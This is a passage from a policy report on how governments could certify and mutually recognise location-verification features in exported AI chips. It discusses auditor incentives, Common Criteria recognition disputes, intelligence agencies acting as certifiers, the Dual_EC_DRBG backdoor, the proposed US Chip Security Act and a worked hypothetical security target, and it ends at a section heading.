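| Main outside check | Cursory review of reports | Repeat measurements for 20% of readings | Certification body reviews the report | BIS approves the audit plan and can penalise failure to carry it out |

Like Gujarat's old rules, the proposal lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor. This is a weakness because an importer that is diverting chips would want the least observant auditor available. An auditor could make every visit in the approved plan and still be easy to fool. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, according to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They advise inspectors to check credentials in advance and confirm that the equipment works, but a lenient auditor would be tempted to rush these steps.

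Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This is equivalent to a monthly chance of about 39%, if the chance is the same for every chip and every month. If auditors randomly missed half of the diversions they should have found, later visits would catch many of the missed cases, and the six-month figure would fall only to 73%. But if half the chips belonged to importers whose auditors *always* ignored diversions, it would fall to about 48%. Further visits by the same auditors would not help, and diverters would try to be audited by them.

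The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 per inspection. Grunewald regards this as an upper limit, because auditors would compete to develop cheaper methods. Competition could lower the cost this way, but an importer that buys an audit only because the law requires it has little reason to pay for a careful one. BIS could watch for audit prices below the cost of the work, which in Gujarat were a sign that auditors had stopped doing it.

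Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors report on exporters' customers. Each report would include a risk rating, and BIS officers would review all high-risk submissions. If "high-risk" meant the auditor's own rating, a lenient auditor could spare a suspicious customer that review by rating it low-risk. Reviewing a random sample of the low-risk reports would be a better test of the auditors.

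These weaknesses don't justify abandoning the proposal, since BIS could assign the auditors itself and collect a standard fee from importers. Re-checks would be harder to provide, because repeating 20% of the inspections, as in Gujarat, would mean about 170 visits a year per million chips, more than a tenth of all the end-use checks BIS now makes. Grunewald estimates that 6 to 14 full-time staff could run the whole programme.

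BIS has had trouble keeping up with its existing checks. Commerce Department OIG (2026) audited whether the agency was completing its post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong on time and holding potential violators accountable. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that the audit found officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. BIS might therefore do better to follow Gujarat's example and give the re-checks to outside technical staff, perhaps at universities or in an allied government, as long as they did not also work for the importers.

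## How states have limited or withheld recognition

A CCRA member can refuse another member's certificate in three ways. Under Article 3, it can refuse if recognition would conflict with its own law or if the product is meant to protect classified information. Under Article 11, it may stop recognising disputed certificates if the members have tried to settle the dispute and failed. Under Article 16, it can leave the CCRA by giving written notice.

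The United States and South Korea have both used purchasing rules to restrict the use of foreign certificates while remaining members of the recognition arrangement. A government that distrusts a location check certified abroad could do the same.

### Whether Article 3 covers export controls

The exception for classified information is narrow. A state may decline a certificate for an application that involves such information, but "in respect of that application only", according to the text on the Common Criteria website. For example, the US Army could refuse a Dutch certificate for a chip that handles military secrets, while the United States continued to recognise the certificate for the chip's other uses. European governments had already written this limit into their own agreement, SOG-IS (1999).

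On a strict reading, Article 3 does not cover a certificate used to enforce export controls. Most of the chips would train or run commercial models in commercial data centres, so they would not protect classified information. Recognition would rarely conflict with export law either, because it only means accepting another scheme's evaluation work. American officials can accept a Dutch laboratory's finding about a chip and still forbid its sale to a particular buyer.

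The broader reading relies on the fact that Article 3 does not limit which laws count. If Congress required an American laboratory to test the location check on every exported chip, treating a Dutch test as equivalent would conflict with American law. The United States could then decline all Dutch certificates for that purpose. A government might also classify its record of where chips are and argue that the chip's key helps protect that record. This argument is weak because the key makes the record more reliable but does not keep it secret.

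The strict reading seems right about classified information, and the broader one about national law. Whether a foreign certificate could be used would therefore depend largely on how legislators worded the rule. It could still provide the evidence if they required a particular vulnerability analysis level, but not if they required a domestic laboratory.

The other two articles suit export controls less well. If American officials doubted one Malaysian evaluation, Article 11 would let them refuse the affected certificate and keep recognising the rest, but they would have to negotiate first, perhaps while the chips were on sale. Leaving under Article 16 would also end recognition for products such as firewalls and printers, even if the dispute were only about chips.

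### The American approved list

The Committee on National Security Systems sets security rules for US military and intelligence computers. Its Policy No. 11, from 2013, requires agencies buying commercial security products for those systems to choose ones that the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) has approved. NIAP, the American certification body under the CCRA, approves a product only if a laboratory has evaluated it against a protection profile that NIAP accepts.

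The aim is to make evaluations comparable, as with the CCRA's 2014 reform. The policy still governs these purchases. It does not exclude foreign laboratories, because NIAP can list a product that another member has certified if the evaluation followed an accepted profile.

The Dutch EAL4 certificate from the earlier example was not based on such a profile. Under the CCRA it counts as EAL2 in the United States, but it would not put the chip on NIAP's list. The vendor would need a new evaluation for that, and if no accepted profile covered location checks, somebody would have to write one first.

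The policy also goes further than the exception for classified information, because US law counts some unclassified computers as national security systems, including those that control weapons or direct military forces. The United States could defend the policy for these computers by arguing that recognition would conflict with national rules, or that a buyer has the right to ask for more than a certificate. A location rule would be harder to defend as a buyer's choice, because it would bind private companies that buy chips with their own money.

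### South Korea's second round of tests

South Korea issues Common Criteria certificates and has agreed to recognise those of other members, but its National Intelligence Service retests many certified products before public bodies may use them. The US Trade Representative's *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* dates the extra requirement to October 2014.

In October 2022 the NIS divided public institutions into three tiers by sensitivity. Universities, public schools and others in the lower two tiers may now use certified products without further checks. But the top tier includes all central ministries and the metropolitan governments, and USTR estimates that the institutions still subject to these checks make up over 90% of the public-sector market.

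USTR does not give the NIS's reasons. The tiers suggest that the NIS is mainly worried about sensitive government networks, which is understandable in a country that North Korean hackers regularly attack. But not everything a ministry buys is for classified work, so the tests probably cover more than Article 3's exception for classified information would.

The United States has urged South Korea to "abide by its obligations as a CCRA member". USTR interprets those obligations to mean that a product certified in one member country should satisfy every other member's certification requirements. The CCRA requires less than this, because members may still set further requirements. The American complaint is more persuasive if the NIS repeats the first laboratory's work, because the arrangement is meant to avoid such repetition.

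If the United States adopted a location rule, USTR's complaint would be awkward for it. On USTR's reading, the United States would have to accept a Malaysian certificate for a chip installed in a Malaysian data centre, and American officials who wanted to run their own tests would be making the same argument as South Korea.

#### Korean encryption

A separate rule requires the network equipment that public agencies buy to use NIS-certified encryption. The NIS certifies only modules based on the Korean ciphers ARIA and SEED, so equipment that relies on AES, the cipher most of the world uses, does not qualify. Foreign vendors therefore have to build a separate product for South Korea, and USTR doubts that this is always worthwhile for them.

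FIPS 140 excludes the Korean ciphers in much the same way, but the burden is unequal. A Korean company that adds AES can sell the product almost anywhere, while an American company that adds ARIA gains only the Korean market.

This complaint still appeared two editions later, in the report USTR (2026) sent to Congress on 31 March. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) summarises that edition and mentions the encryption rule but not the repeat tests, so it is less clear whether those tests still apply in the same form.

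The new edition also objects that in May 2025 South Korea's science ministry allowed only Korean companies to bid to supply high-performance GPUs and cloud services. A ministry official defended the decision by citing "specific circumstances", according to Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* (2026). The dispute was about who could bid, so a certificate for the chips would not have helped an excluded American company.

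### The FCC and Chinese laboratories

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has gone much further than either purchasing rule. It requires approval for devices that transmit radio signals, such as phones and routers. Private laboratories test the devices, and private certification bodies approve them on the FCC's behalf. Since 2025 the FCC has rejected results from some laboratories because of who owns them, and it plans to reject results from others because of where they are located.

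#### Ownership

In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies owned or controlled by organisations on various US government lists, including foreign adversary governments. A stake of 10% or more counts as ownership, and laboratories must report stakes of 5% or more. The FCC called the ban critical for national security and supply chain integrity.

The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order adopted on 30 April, reports that 23 laboratories had lost recognition. Elsewhere it gives the number as 21, and its list of 23 includes one laboratory twice. At least two of the listed laboratories, UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC, are joint ventures involving well-known Western testing companies.

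The FCC is still enforcing the ban. D'Attaray (2026) reports in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* that the agency removed SGS-CSTC Shenzhen in November 2026, after a proceeding that began in July. SGS, a Swiss group, also owns SGS Brightsight, the laboratory that evaluated Nvidia's vehicle software for a Dutch certificate. The ban does not extend to Brightsight, because the state-owned stake was in the Shenzhen laboratory, not the group. Many testing companies work in both China and the West, so a government that applied this kind of rule to chip evaluations would have to investigate each laboratory's ownership separately.

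The FCC did not have to show that any of these laboratories had produced a false result. Accreditation would not have settled the matter either, because the FCC notes that accreditation bodies assess competence and do not consider national security. A chip rule would need a similar check on ownership, separate from the check on competence. This check matters more for chips than for phones, because a laboratory that tests a chip by attacking it may receive the design files and would learn how to defeat the chip's security.

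#### Location

The April order also gave faster reviews to some devices with new technology if a "trusted" laboratory had tested them. The FCC counts a laboratory as trusted if it is in the United States or in an economy that has promised, through a mutual recognition agreement or a trade agreement, to treat American laboratories equally. Most of these changes took effect on 15 June (FCC, 2026).

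On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to stop recognising laboratories in countries without such an agreement. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 December 2028. Chinese laboratories tested more than 82% of the new devices approved for sale in the United States in 2025, according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026). American laboratories handle about 4%. If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as they do now.

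According to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), FCC chair Brendan Carr said Chinese laboratories see confidential information months before a product's release and could steal it or let insecure equipment into the country. China's commerce ministry replied that the ban would raise costs and slow deliveries. It also said China had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement, but the United States had responded negatively. If so, the lack of an agreement, the formal ground for excluding Chinese laboratories, is partly the United States' own choice.

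Reciprocity is also an odd test of security. The FCC lists Malaysia among the countries with a suitable trade agreement, and quotes Malaysia's promise to treat American laboratories no worse than its own. That promise helps American laboratories, but it is not evidence that a Malaysian laboratory is honest or can keep a secret. For chips, a state would need to check both, and should not treat a market access agreement as a substitute.

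The FCC's rules concern radio equipment, so they do not directly affect Common Criteria or FIPS certificates. They may not affect AI servers much either, because suppliers can generally sell equipment without a radio transmitter once they declare that it complies. The FCC does not require them to use a recognised laboratory for this, and in April it declined, for now, to add that requirement.

The FCC's mutual recognition agreements are a better model for chip certificates than its bans. The FCC takes part in eight of these agreements. Taiwan, which is outside the CCRA, has joined the Asia-Pacific one as Chinese Taipei. According to the FCC, each agreement sets out how the United States can challenge the competence of a foreign certification body and withdraw recognition from it. A similar procedure for location checks would let a state act against one weak certifier without rejecting every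 certificate from the certifier's country.

### Why the United Kingdom and New Zealand stopped issuing

Two CCRA members have stopped issuing certificates, but neither did so out of distrust. In 2019 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre questioned the relevance of evaluating single products, arguing that security depends on good product development, sound system design, awareness of threats and quick responses to them. It concluded that a national scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of its resources", according to Common Criteria. The United Kingdom still recognises other members' certificates and offered to keep helping write collaborative profiles.

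New Zealand ran a joint scheme with Australia. It gave up its issuing status to reflect how much work it was actually contributing, and Australia now runs the scheme alone. The announcement appeared on the Common Criteria website in November 2022, more than a year after the change took effect.

The British argument partly applies to AI chips. After EUCLEAK, the speed with which vendors could supply and certify a patch mattered most. But the centre also cited weak demand, and a law requiring certified location checks would immediately create demand.

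### Intelligence agencies as certifiers

Some of the bodies that issue certificates belong to agencies that also break into foreign computers. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs NIAP, the US certifier. Canada's certifier is part of its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, which also runs the Canadian half of the FIPS 140 programme. Australia's is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and Spain's is part of the national intelligence service.

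Other members run their schemes through civilian bodies. India uses its electronics ministry, Turkey uses its national standards institution, and the Netherlands uses its digital infrastructure authority.

The double role creates a conflict of interest unrelated to fees. If an agency's certifiers learn of a weakness in a chip, their colleagues may want to exploit it in other countries before anyone fixes it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but foreign governments have no part in it.

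The NSA would have mixed interests in evaluating a location check. It would presumably want a check that smugglers can't defeat, since enforcing export controls serves American security, but it might also welcome a way to read data from the same chips in foreign data centres. The Dutch officials could trust an American certificate that the check resists smugglers and still worry about NSA access to data.

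### Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-known reason for this worry is Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four random number generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006. The NSA had promoted it. The generator keeps a secret number and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the number. Each round has two steps:

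1. The generator multiplies *P* by its secret number. The x-coordinate of the result becomes its new secret, *s*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, drops 16 bits of the x-coordinate and outputs the rest.

The standard supplied *P* and *Q* without showing how anyone had chosen them. Suppose that whoever chose them knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could take a single output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying this point by *d* gives

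*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

The x-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret, so the person could predict everything it produced from then on.

On an AI chip, this could defeat the location check. Someone who knew *d* could observe one random number that the chip sent unencrypted, predict the secret number in its next signature, and calculate the chip's private key. They could then answer the check from anywhere. A laboratory testing the chip would see only correct outputs.

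Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007, though they did not allege that the NSA had planted one. NIST left the generator in the standard. Vendors could in principle have removed the danger by generating their own points, but Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation wrote in 2013 that modules with the generator had to use the published points to comply with FIPS 140-2, which was required for a certificate. Marquess also disclosed that OpenSSL's version had passed validation despite a bug that stopped it from working at all in normal use.

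#### What it cost

In September 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and *The New York Times* linked the documents to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised against using it. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

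Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*. The circumstantial evidence is strong, because the agency backed a slow generator whose constants had no published origin, and kept backing it after researchers warned of a potential trapdoor. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the trapdoor.

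An intruder also took advantage of the weakness. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers discovered that the intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, which would have let the intruder decrypt the firewalls' private traffic. A government that wants secret access to AI chips should expect smugglers and rival states to look for the same access.

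When the NSA proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts from countries including the US allies Germany, Japan and Israel resisted, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG, Reuters reported in 2017. The NSA dropped the weaker versions, but the International Organization for Standardization rejected the rest in 2018, although no one had published a practical attack on the full ciphers. The NSA's reputation had become a reason to refuse its work even without a known flaw, and a location check from the agency could meet the same resistance.

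#### What NIST changed

NIST removed the generator from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. An outside review panel concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but needed enough expertise of its own to reject it. In 2016 NIST published principles for developing cryptographic standards, including openness and transparency. It also chose its new quantum-resistant algorithms through a public international competition, and European cryptographers helped design many of the winners.

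These improvements let outsiders examine a proposed algorithm and its constants before NIST approves it, but they apply to standards, not to the evaluation of particular products. A certifier's discussions with a laboratory about how to attack a chip are still confidential, so a foreign government can't see whether the certifier ignored a useful weakness.

### The case for using these agencies

Intelligence agencies know a great deal about attacks, and excluding them would mean losing that knowledge. The history of DES, the other American standard that the NSA was suspected of weakening, shows both the benefit and the risk of involving them. The agency influenced the design of the cipher's substitution tables in the 1970s, and critics suspected a backdoor. When academics published a powerful new attack around 1990, the tables resisted it unusually well, and IBM later confirmed that its designers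 had already known about the attack. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which eventually made DES easy to break by trying every key.

The NSA reported a serious flaw in how Windows checked certain digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2020. The agency could have kept the flaw secret for its own use. The disclosure is evidence that the agency sometimes puts defense ahead of intelligence gathering, though it doesn't show how many other flaws the agency keeps secret.

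For AI chips, the intelligence agencies' most valuable knowledge may be about other states' abilities. A commercial laboratory can judge how long its own staff would need to extract a key, but an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has already extracted keys from similar hardware. The agency probably couldn't explain this to an ally without revealing its sources, so the ally would have to take its refusal or approval largely on trust.

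The agency could contribute this expertise by suggesting attacks to the laboratory, while a civilian body decides whether to issue the certificate. People outside government also have useful knowledge of attacks, and they found both ROCA and EUCLEAK. Germany's BSI began in 1991 as an offshoot of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and now answers to the interior ministry. Under such a separation, an agency could still keep a flaw to itself, but foreign governments would be dealing with a certifier that has no role in spying on them.

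## How a shared certificate for a location-verifying chip could work

States will pay for a shared certificate only if some law gives it a use. The US Chip Security Act is the most likely to do so, but it would let the Commerce Department choose how to check chips and decide what counts as proof that the method works.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

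House Republicans published the text of the defence bill a few days later. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two of its provisions. One caps shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume supplied to users in the United States. The other bars licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The report doesn't mention location checks, so it doesn't show whether the Chip Security Act survived the negotiations. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill.

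The Act's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, had offered a full version in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed it since. Under the June text, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip that leaves the United States or moves between or within foreign countries. Four kinds qualify:

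- Periodic audits or inventories at the data centre.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable.
- Delay-based location verification, using a trusted server and secure software or firmware.
- Anything else that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

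The "attestations" in the text are periodic statements by a company, not messages signed by a chip. Commerce could meet the whole requirement with audits and company statements, in which case no exporter would need a location check to certify.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The last column assumes 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Commerce's task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | Late July 2027 |
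| 270 days | Propose regulations | Late September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms | End of 2027 |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess possible improvements | End of 2028 onwards |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require the improvements, if it chooses | End of 2030, for the first assessment |

The text does not name a security standard, call for testing by an outside laboratory or give foreign certificates a role. It treats allies mainly as export destinations, because the requirement covers exports to any foreign country, though Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and company. Commerce must explain how the rules would work in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict what a chip may report.

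Two provisions could still lead to a shared certificate. Commerce's first report may recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips have these mechanisms. The original U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 referred to larger and more streamlined shipments to international partners, which would give an ally a commercial reason to cooperate. The later assessments must also examine how easily somebody could tamper with each mechanism and estimate what it would cost to defeat one at scale. A Common Criteria vulnerability analysis produces much of this evidence, so certification fits the improvements due from 2028 better than it fits the first rule.

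The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. It does not forbid stronger hardware either, since it does not change Commerce's other export powers, but a rule made under the Act would probably accept whatever protection the key already has. Buyers and governments could then use a certificate to see which chips protect the key well.

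Commerce would also have few staff for the work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would add work for ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes nothing for evaluating chips, so vendors or another agency would have to pay for that.

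### Supporters and the chip industry

Supporters argue that current export controls depend too much on what buyers say. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast said the government needs confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports.

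The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's own engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia has since told many of its overseas customers to run its own monitoring tool, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible. The objection that tracking is untested is fairer, at least for tracking that has to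 work when a smuggler tries to defeat it.

Another objection is that the mechanism could itself make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that vendors would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive government computers are, or even disable them. The paper addresses an earlier Senate version, which asked officials to study ways of modifying a chip's functions. The June text partly meets the objection, since it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Someone would still have to examine the firmware to find out whether it undermines security, which is a good argument for an outside evaluation.

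### Allied plans and earlier proposals

No allied government appears to have announced a location rule. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, but the permit doesn't involve any function in the chip. The MATCH Act, one of the other two bills attached to the defence bill, would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Faisal. The June text of the Chip Security Act has no such timetable for allies.

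No one seems to have published a plan for using Common Criteria or FIPS 140 to certify a chip governance feature. Researchers have proposed location checks, registries and auditors in some detail, but have mostly not said who would certify the chip or which other states would accept the result.

### A hypothetical security target

In this invented case, a Californian company designs an AI chip with a location check, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A laboratory in either Japan or the Netherlands evaluates it. A Dutch firm then installs 20,000 of the chips in Malaysia, where a timing server in Kuala Lumpur checks them every day.

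#### The boundary

The company draws the boundary around the chip's security block, which includes the memory that holds the key, the random number source, the signing circuit, the start-up code that fingerprints the firmware, and the block's own firmware. The computing cores, the driver on the host computer, the timing server and the registry are outside the boundary.

If the security block and the cores share one piece of silicon, a smuggler can't separate them. But many large processors now consist of several pieces of silicon in one package, and the security block may be on its own piece. In that case, the boundary should include the link between the pieces, and the cores should not start without their original block. Otherwise, a smuggler might take the cores to Shenzhen and leave the block in Malaysia, where the check would still correctly locate it.

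#### Threats, functions and tests

| Threat | Required function | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The owner extracts the key by opening the chip, inducing faults or measuring emissions | The block resists these attacks and never exports the key | Vulnerability analysis at level 5, with enough samples to destroy some |
| The owner installs altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw | The block accepts only signed firmware and refuses earlier versions | Try to load both, including while disturbing the chip's power supply |
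| The owner replays old replies or predicts new ones | Every reply signs a fresh challenge, using unpredictable random numbers | Replay messages, and examine large batches of keys and signatures for patterns |
| A factory worker copies keys | Each chip generates its own key, and only the public half leaves it | Audit the factory and inspect the code that generates keys |
| Somebody uses the location channel to read data or disable the chip | The channel carries only challenges and replies, and the block can't read customers' data | Review the source code and send malformed messages |

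The owner is the attacker in three of the five rows, so the company couldn't copy its assumptions from the Common Criteria profile for network devices, which relies on trustworthy administrators and a physically protected site.

The last row protects the owner and the host country. Malaysian officials may care less about smuggling than about what an American chip could send out of their data centres. Evidence on that point would make the certificate useful to them too, and would also answer the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's objection.

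The designer can make the timing claim easier to certify by having the server subtract nothing for signing time, so nobody has to find the fastest possible signature. Suppose the server accepts only replies that arrive within 6 ms. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must then be within 900 km of Kuala Lumpur, and so outside China. A correctly located chip 300 km away, connected by fibre, uses 3 ms for the round trip, leaving 3 ms for signing and network delays. The laboratory only has to confirm that the block reliably produces a signature in under, say, 2 ms. If the block is slower, correctly located chips fail the check, but a smuggler gains nothing.

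#### Assumptions about the timing server

The security target would list what has to be true outside the chip:

- The server is where its operator says it is. Surveyors can confirm this when they install it, and other servers can time its replies to find out whether anyone has moved it.
- Its clock measures short intervals correctly and starts when the challenge leaves.
- Nobody can learn a challenge before the server sends it.
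- The registry holds the right public key for every chip.

The location check works only if the challenges stay secret until the server sends them. If a smuggler obtained them in advance, a chip in Shenzhen could sign them and send the answers to an accomplice near the server, who would return each one on time. The signatures would be genuine, and the chip would appear to be near the server. Even a perfectly secure chip could not prevent this, so the states relying on the check would need a separate audit of how the server generates and stores its challenges.

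Assessing security at the factory also requires evidence from outside the laboratory. The June text exempts companies that only manufacture chips from its requirements, so the designer would have to arrange auditors' access by contract. This is feasible because Taiwan's TSMC already admits Common Criteria auditors to sites where it makes smart-card chips.

### What existing profiles already cover

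Using the Dedicated Security Components profile would save the most drafting. It already has requirements for protecting firmware, preventing a return to old versions and reporting on the component's state, and all CCRA members recognise certificates based on it. But it only requires evaluators to consider an attacker of basic ability, so a smuggler with a good laboratory could still extract the key from a chip that satisfies the profile.

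In 2022, Germany's BSI certified a more demanding profile for secure subsystems inside larger chips. The industry association Eurosmart developed it for designs that build the equivalent of a smart card into a phone processor. This is close to the layout of an AI chip, because the subsystem shares a power supply and sometimes memory with much larger circuitry that must be treated as untrusted. The profile requires EAL4 with vulnerability analysis raised to level 5, which is what the hypothetical target needs. But it isn't a collaborative profile, so CCRA members outside Europe have to recognise a certificate based on it only up to EAL2.

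Neither profile sets a time limit for replies or deals with location. A short add-on, called a module in the Common Criteria, is probably the quickest way to fill the gap. It would set the time limit for replies, the rules for challenges and the limits on the location channel. The company could combine it with the German profile for a strong evaluation, or an international group could attach it to the Dedicated Security Components profile for wide recognition. The add-on alone wouldn't make that profile assume a stronger attacker, a change that 36 governments would find harder to agree on.

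### The certificate in use

#### Recognition

Suppose the company chooses the Dutch laboratory and the chip passes at level 5. The chip then receives an EU certificate at the "high" level, provided the certifier accepts the security block as a device similar to a smart card. Every EU country recognises the full result. The United States, Japan and Malaysia would count it as EAL2 at most, and it is unclear whether they have promised even that for certificates issued under the EU scheme.

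If the Japanese laboratory does the same work, the United States, Malaysia and the Netherlands recognise the certificate up to EAL2, but it would not satisfy a Dutch law that required an EU certificate. A company would choose the Netherlands if it cared most about European buyers, or Japan if it wanted a predictable minimum level of recognition in many countries.

Washington could solve its part of the problem alone if Commerce announced that it would accept a level 5 evaluation from named foreign certifiers as evidence of "significant confidence" under the Act's open-ended fourth option. This would need no treaty, much as browser makers accept FIPS certificates without an agreement with the programme. But Commerce could remove a certifier from the list at any time, and a vendor that had paid for a Dutch evaluation, for example, would bear the loss if the Dutch certifier were removed.

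#### A firmware update

Eight months later, the company improves the firmware that manages the computing cores. That code is outside the boundary, so the certificate still applies. In month 14, the company must fix a fault in the security block's own firmware.

When a company changes a product certified under the Common Criteria, it describes the change and its effects on security in an impact analysis. If the certifier considers the change minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without another full evaluation. A change to the signing code would almost certainly count as major, and the new version would have to go back to the laboratory.

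If the American, Dutch and Malaysian authorities kept separate lists of approved firmware, a legitimate chip could pass one country's check and fail another's. A single list signed by the certifier would prevent that. Each entry would have an expiry date, so an old version would stop working even if an official forgot to remove it.

#### A discovered flaw

In the third year, a researcher finds that the signing circuit leaks the key through its electromagnetic emissions. The attack takes a day with the chip and some specialised equipment. The researcher tells the company and the certifier. The certifier should warn every participating government at once and name the faulty component as well as the product. Estonia learned of the ROCA flaw late partly because an earlier warning had not named the faulty component.

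The company produces a patch within six months. The patch stops new attacks but doesn't invalidate keys that smugglers have already copied. If a smuggler copied a chip's key in March and the owner installed the patch in September, the copy would still produce valid replies in October.

A patched chip can't securely replace its key by generating a new one and signing it with the old one, because anyone with a copy of the old key can do the same. The server would receive two new keys with equally good signatures and couldn't tell which came from the chip. If the smuggler registered first, the real chip would look like the impostor.

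An inspector could resolve this by connecting to each server and registering the new keys. The Dutch firm has 2,500 servers in Malaysia, with eight chips in each. A team that handled 100 servers a day would need five working weeks for this one site, and would have to make sure that nobody had hidden a cheap imitation inside a real server.

It would be better to prepare for a stolen key when designing the chip. The block could contain a second key, used only to register replacement keys, with a different signature method and a permanent limit on the number of uses. A flaw in the everyday signing code would then be less likely to expose both keys. The security target should require this recovery function from the start, because a firmware patch can't reliably add a new secret to a chip whose only secret may have been stolen.

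#### Withdrawal

The certifier withdraws the certificate for the old firmware and publishes the reason, the affected versions and the date from which it no longer trusts their replies. Investigators may have to reconsider months of successful checks made after that date. The CCRA does not oblige the United States or Malaysia to act on the withdrawal, so each could continue to accept the old version.

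Because the American rule covers a range of mechanisms, Commerce could stop accepting replies from unpatched chips and let their owners rely on physical audits until inspectors had registered new keys. The chips would stay lawful, and the owners would have a reason to cooperate because audits are a nuisance. The final rule may also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, after a reasonable time for repair. States sharing a certificate should agree on the length of that repair period in advance. Otherwise, one might open a smuggling investigation while another was still waiting for the patch.

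### Three ways to share the certificate

#### The CCRA as it stands

The company could apply today and get a certificate that 36 states recognise up to EAL2. The certificate would be good evidence that the location check exists, works as described and withstands simple attacks. It might also satisfy a first American rule, which can require only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

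An EAL2 evaluation isn't enough to show that the chip can resist a smuggler with a laboratory, and other governments could ignore any deeper work by the Dutch or Japanese evaluators. A government that wanted to refuse the certificate could usually do so by requiring more than EAL2, without invoking Article 3.

#### A new collaborative profile

A profile for location checks would raise the recognised level to at most EAL4 and give every laboratory the same tests. Vendors could no longer choose convenient assumptions about administrators or timing. Of the three routes, this one is most likely to produce certificates that officials in different countries can compare.

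Time is the main difficulty. If a group started in January 2027 and took as long as the security components group did, it would finish around October 2030, just before the latest date for the first improved American requirements. That would leave hardly any time to evaluate a chip. A module added to the existing profile could be faster. Even with a module, recognition would not cover resistance to a well-equipped smuggler, and Article 3 would still apply.

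#### A separate agreement

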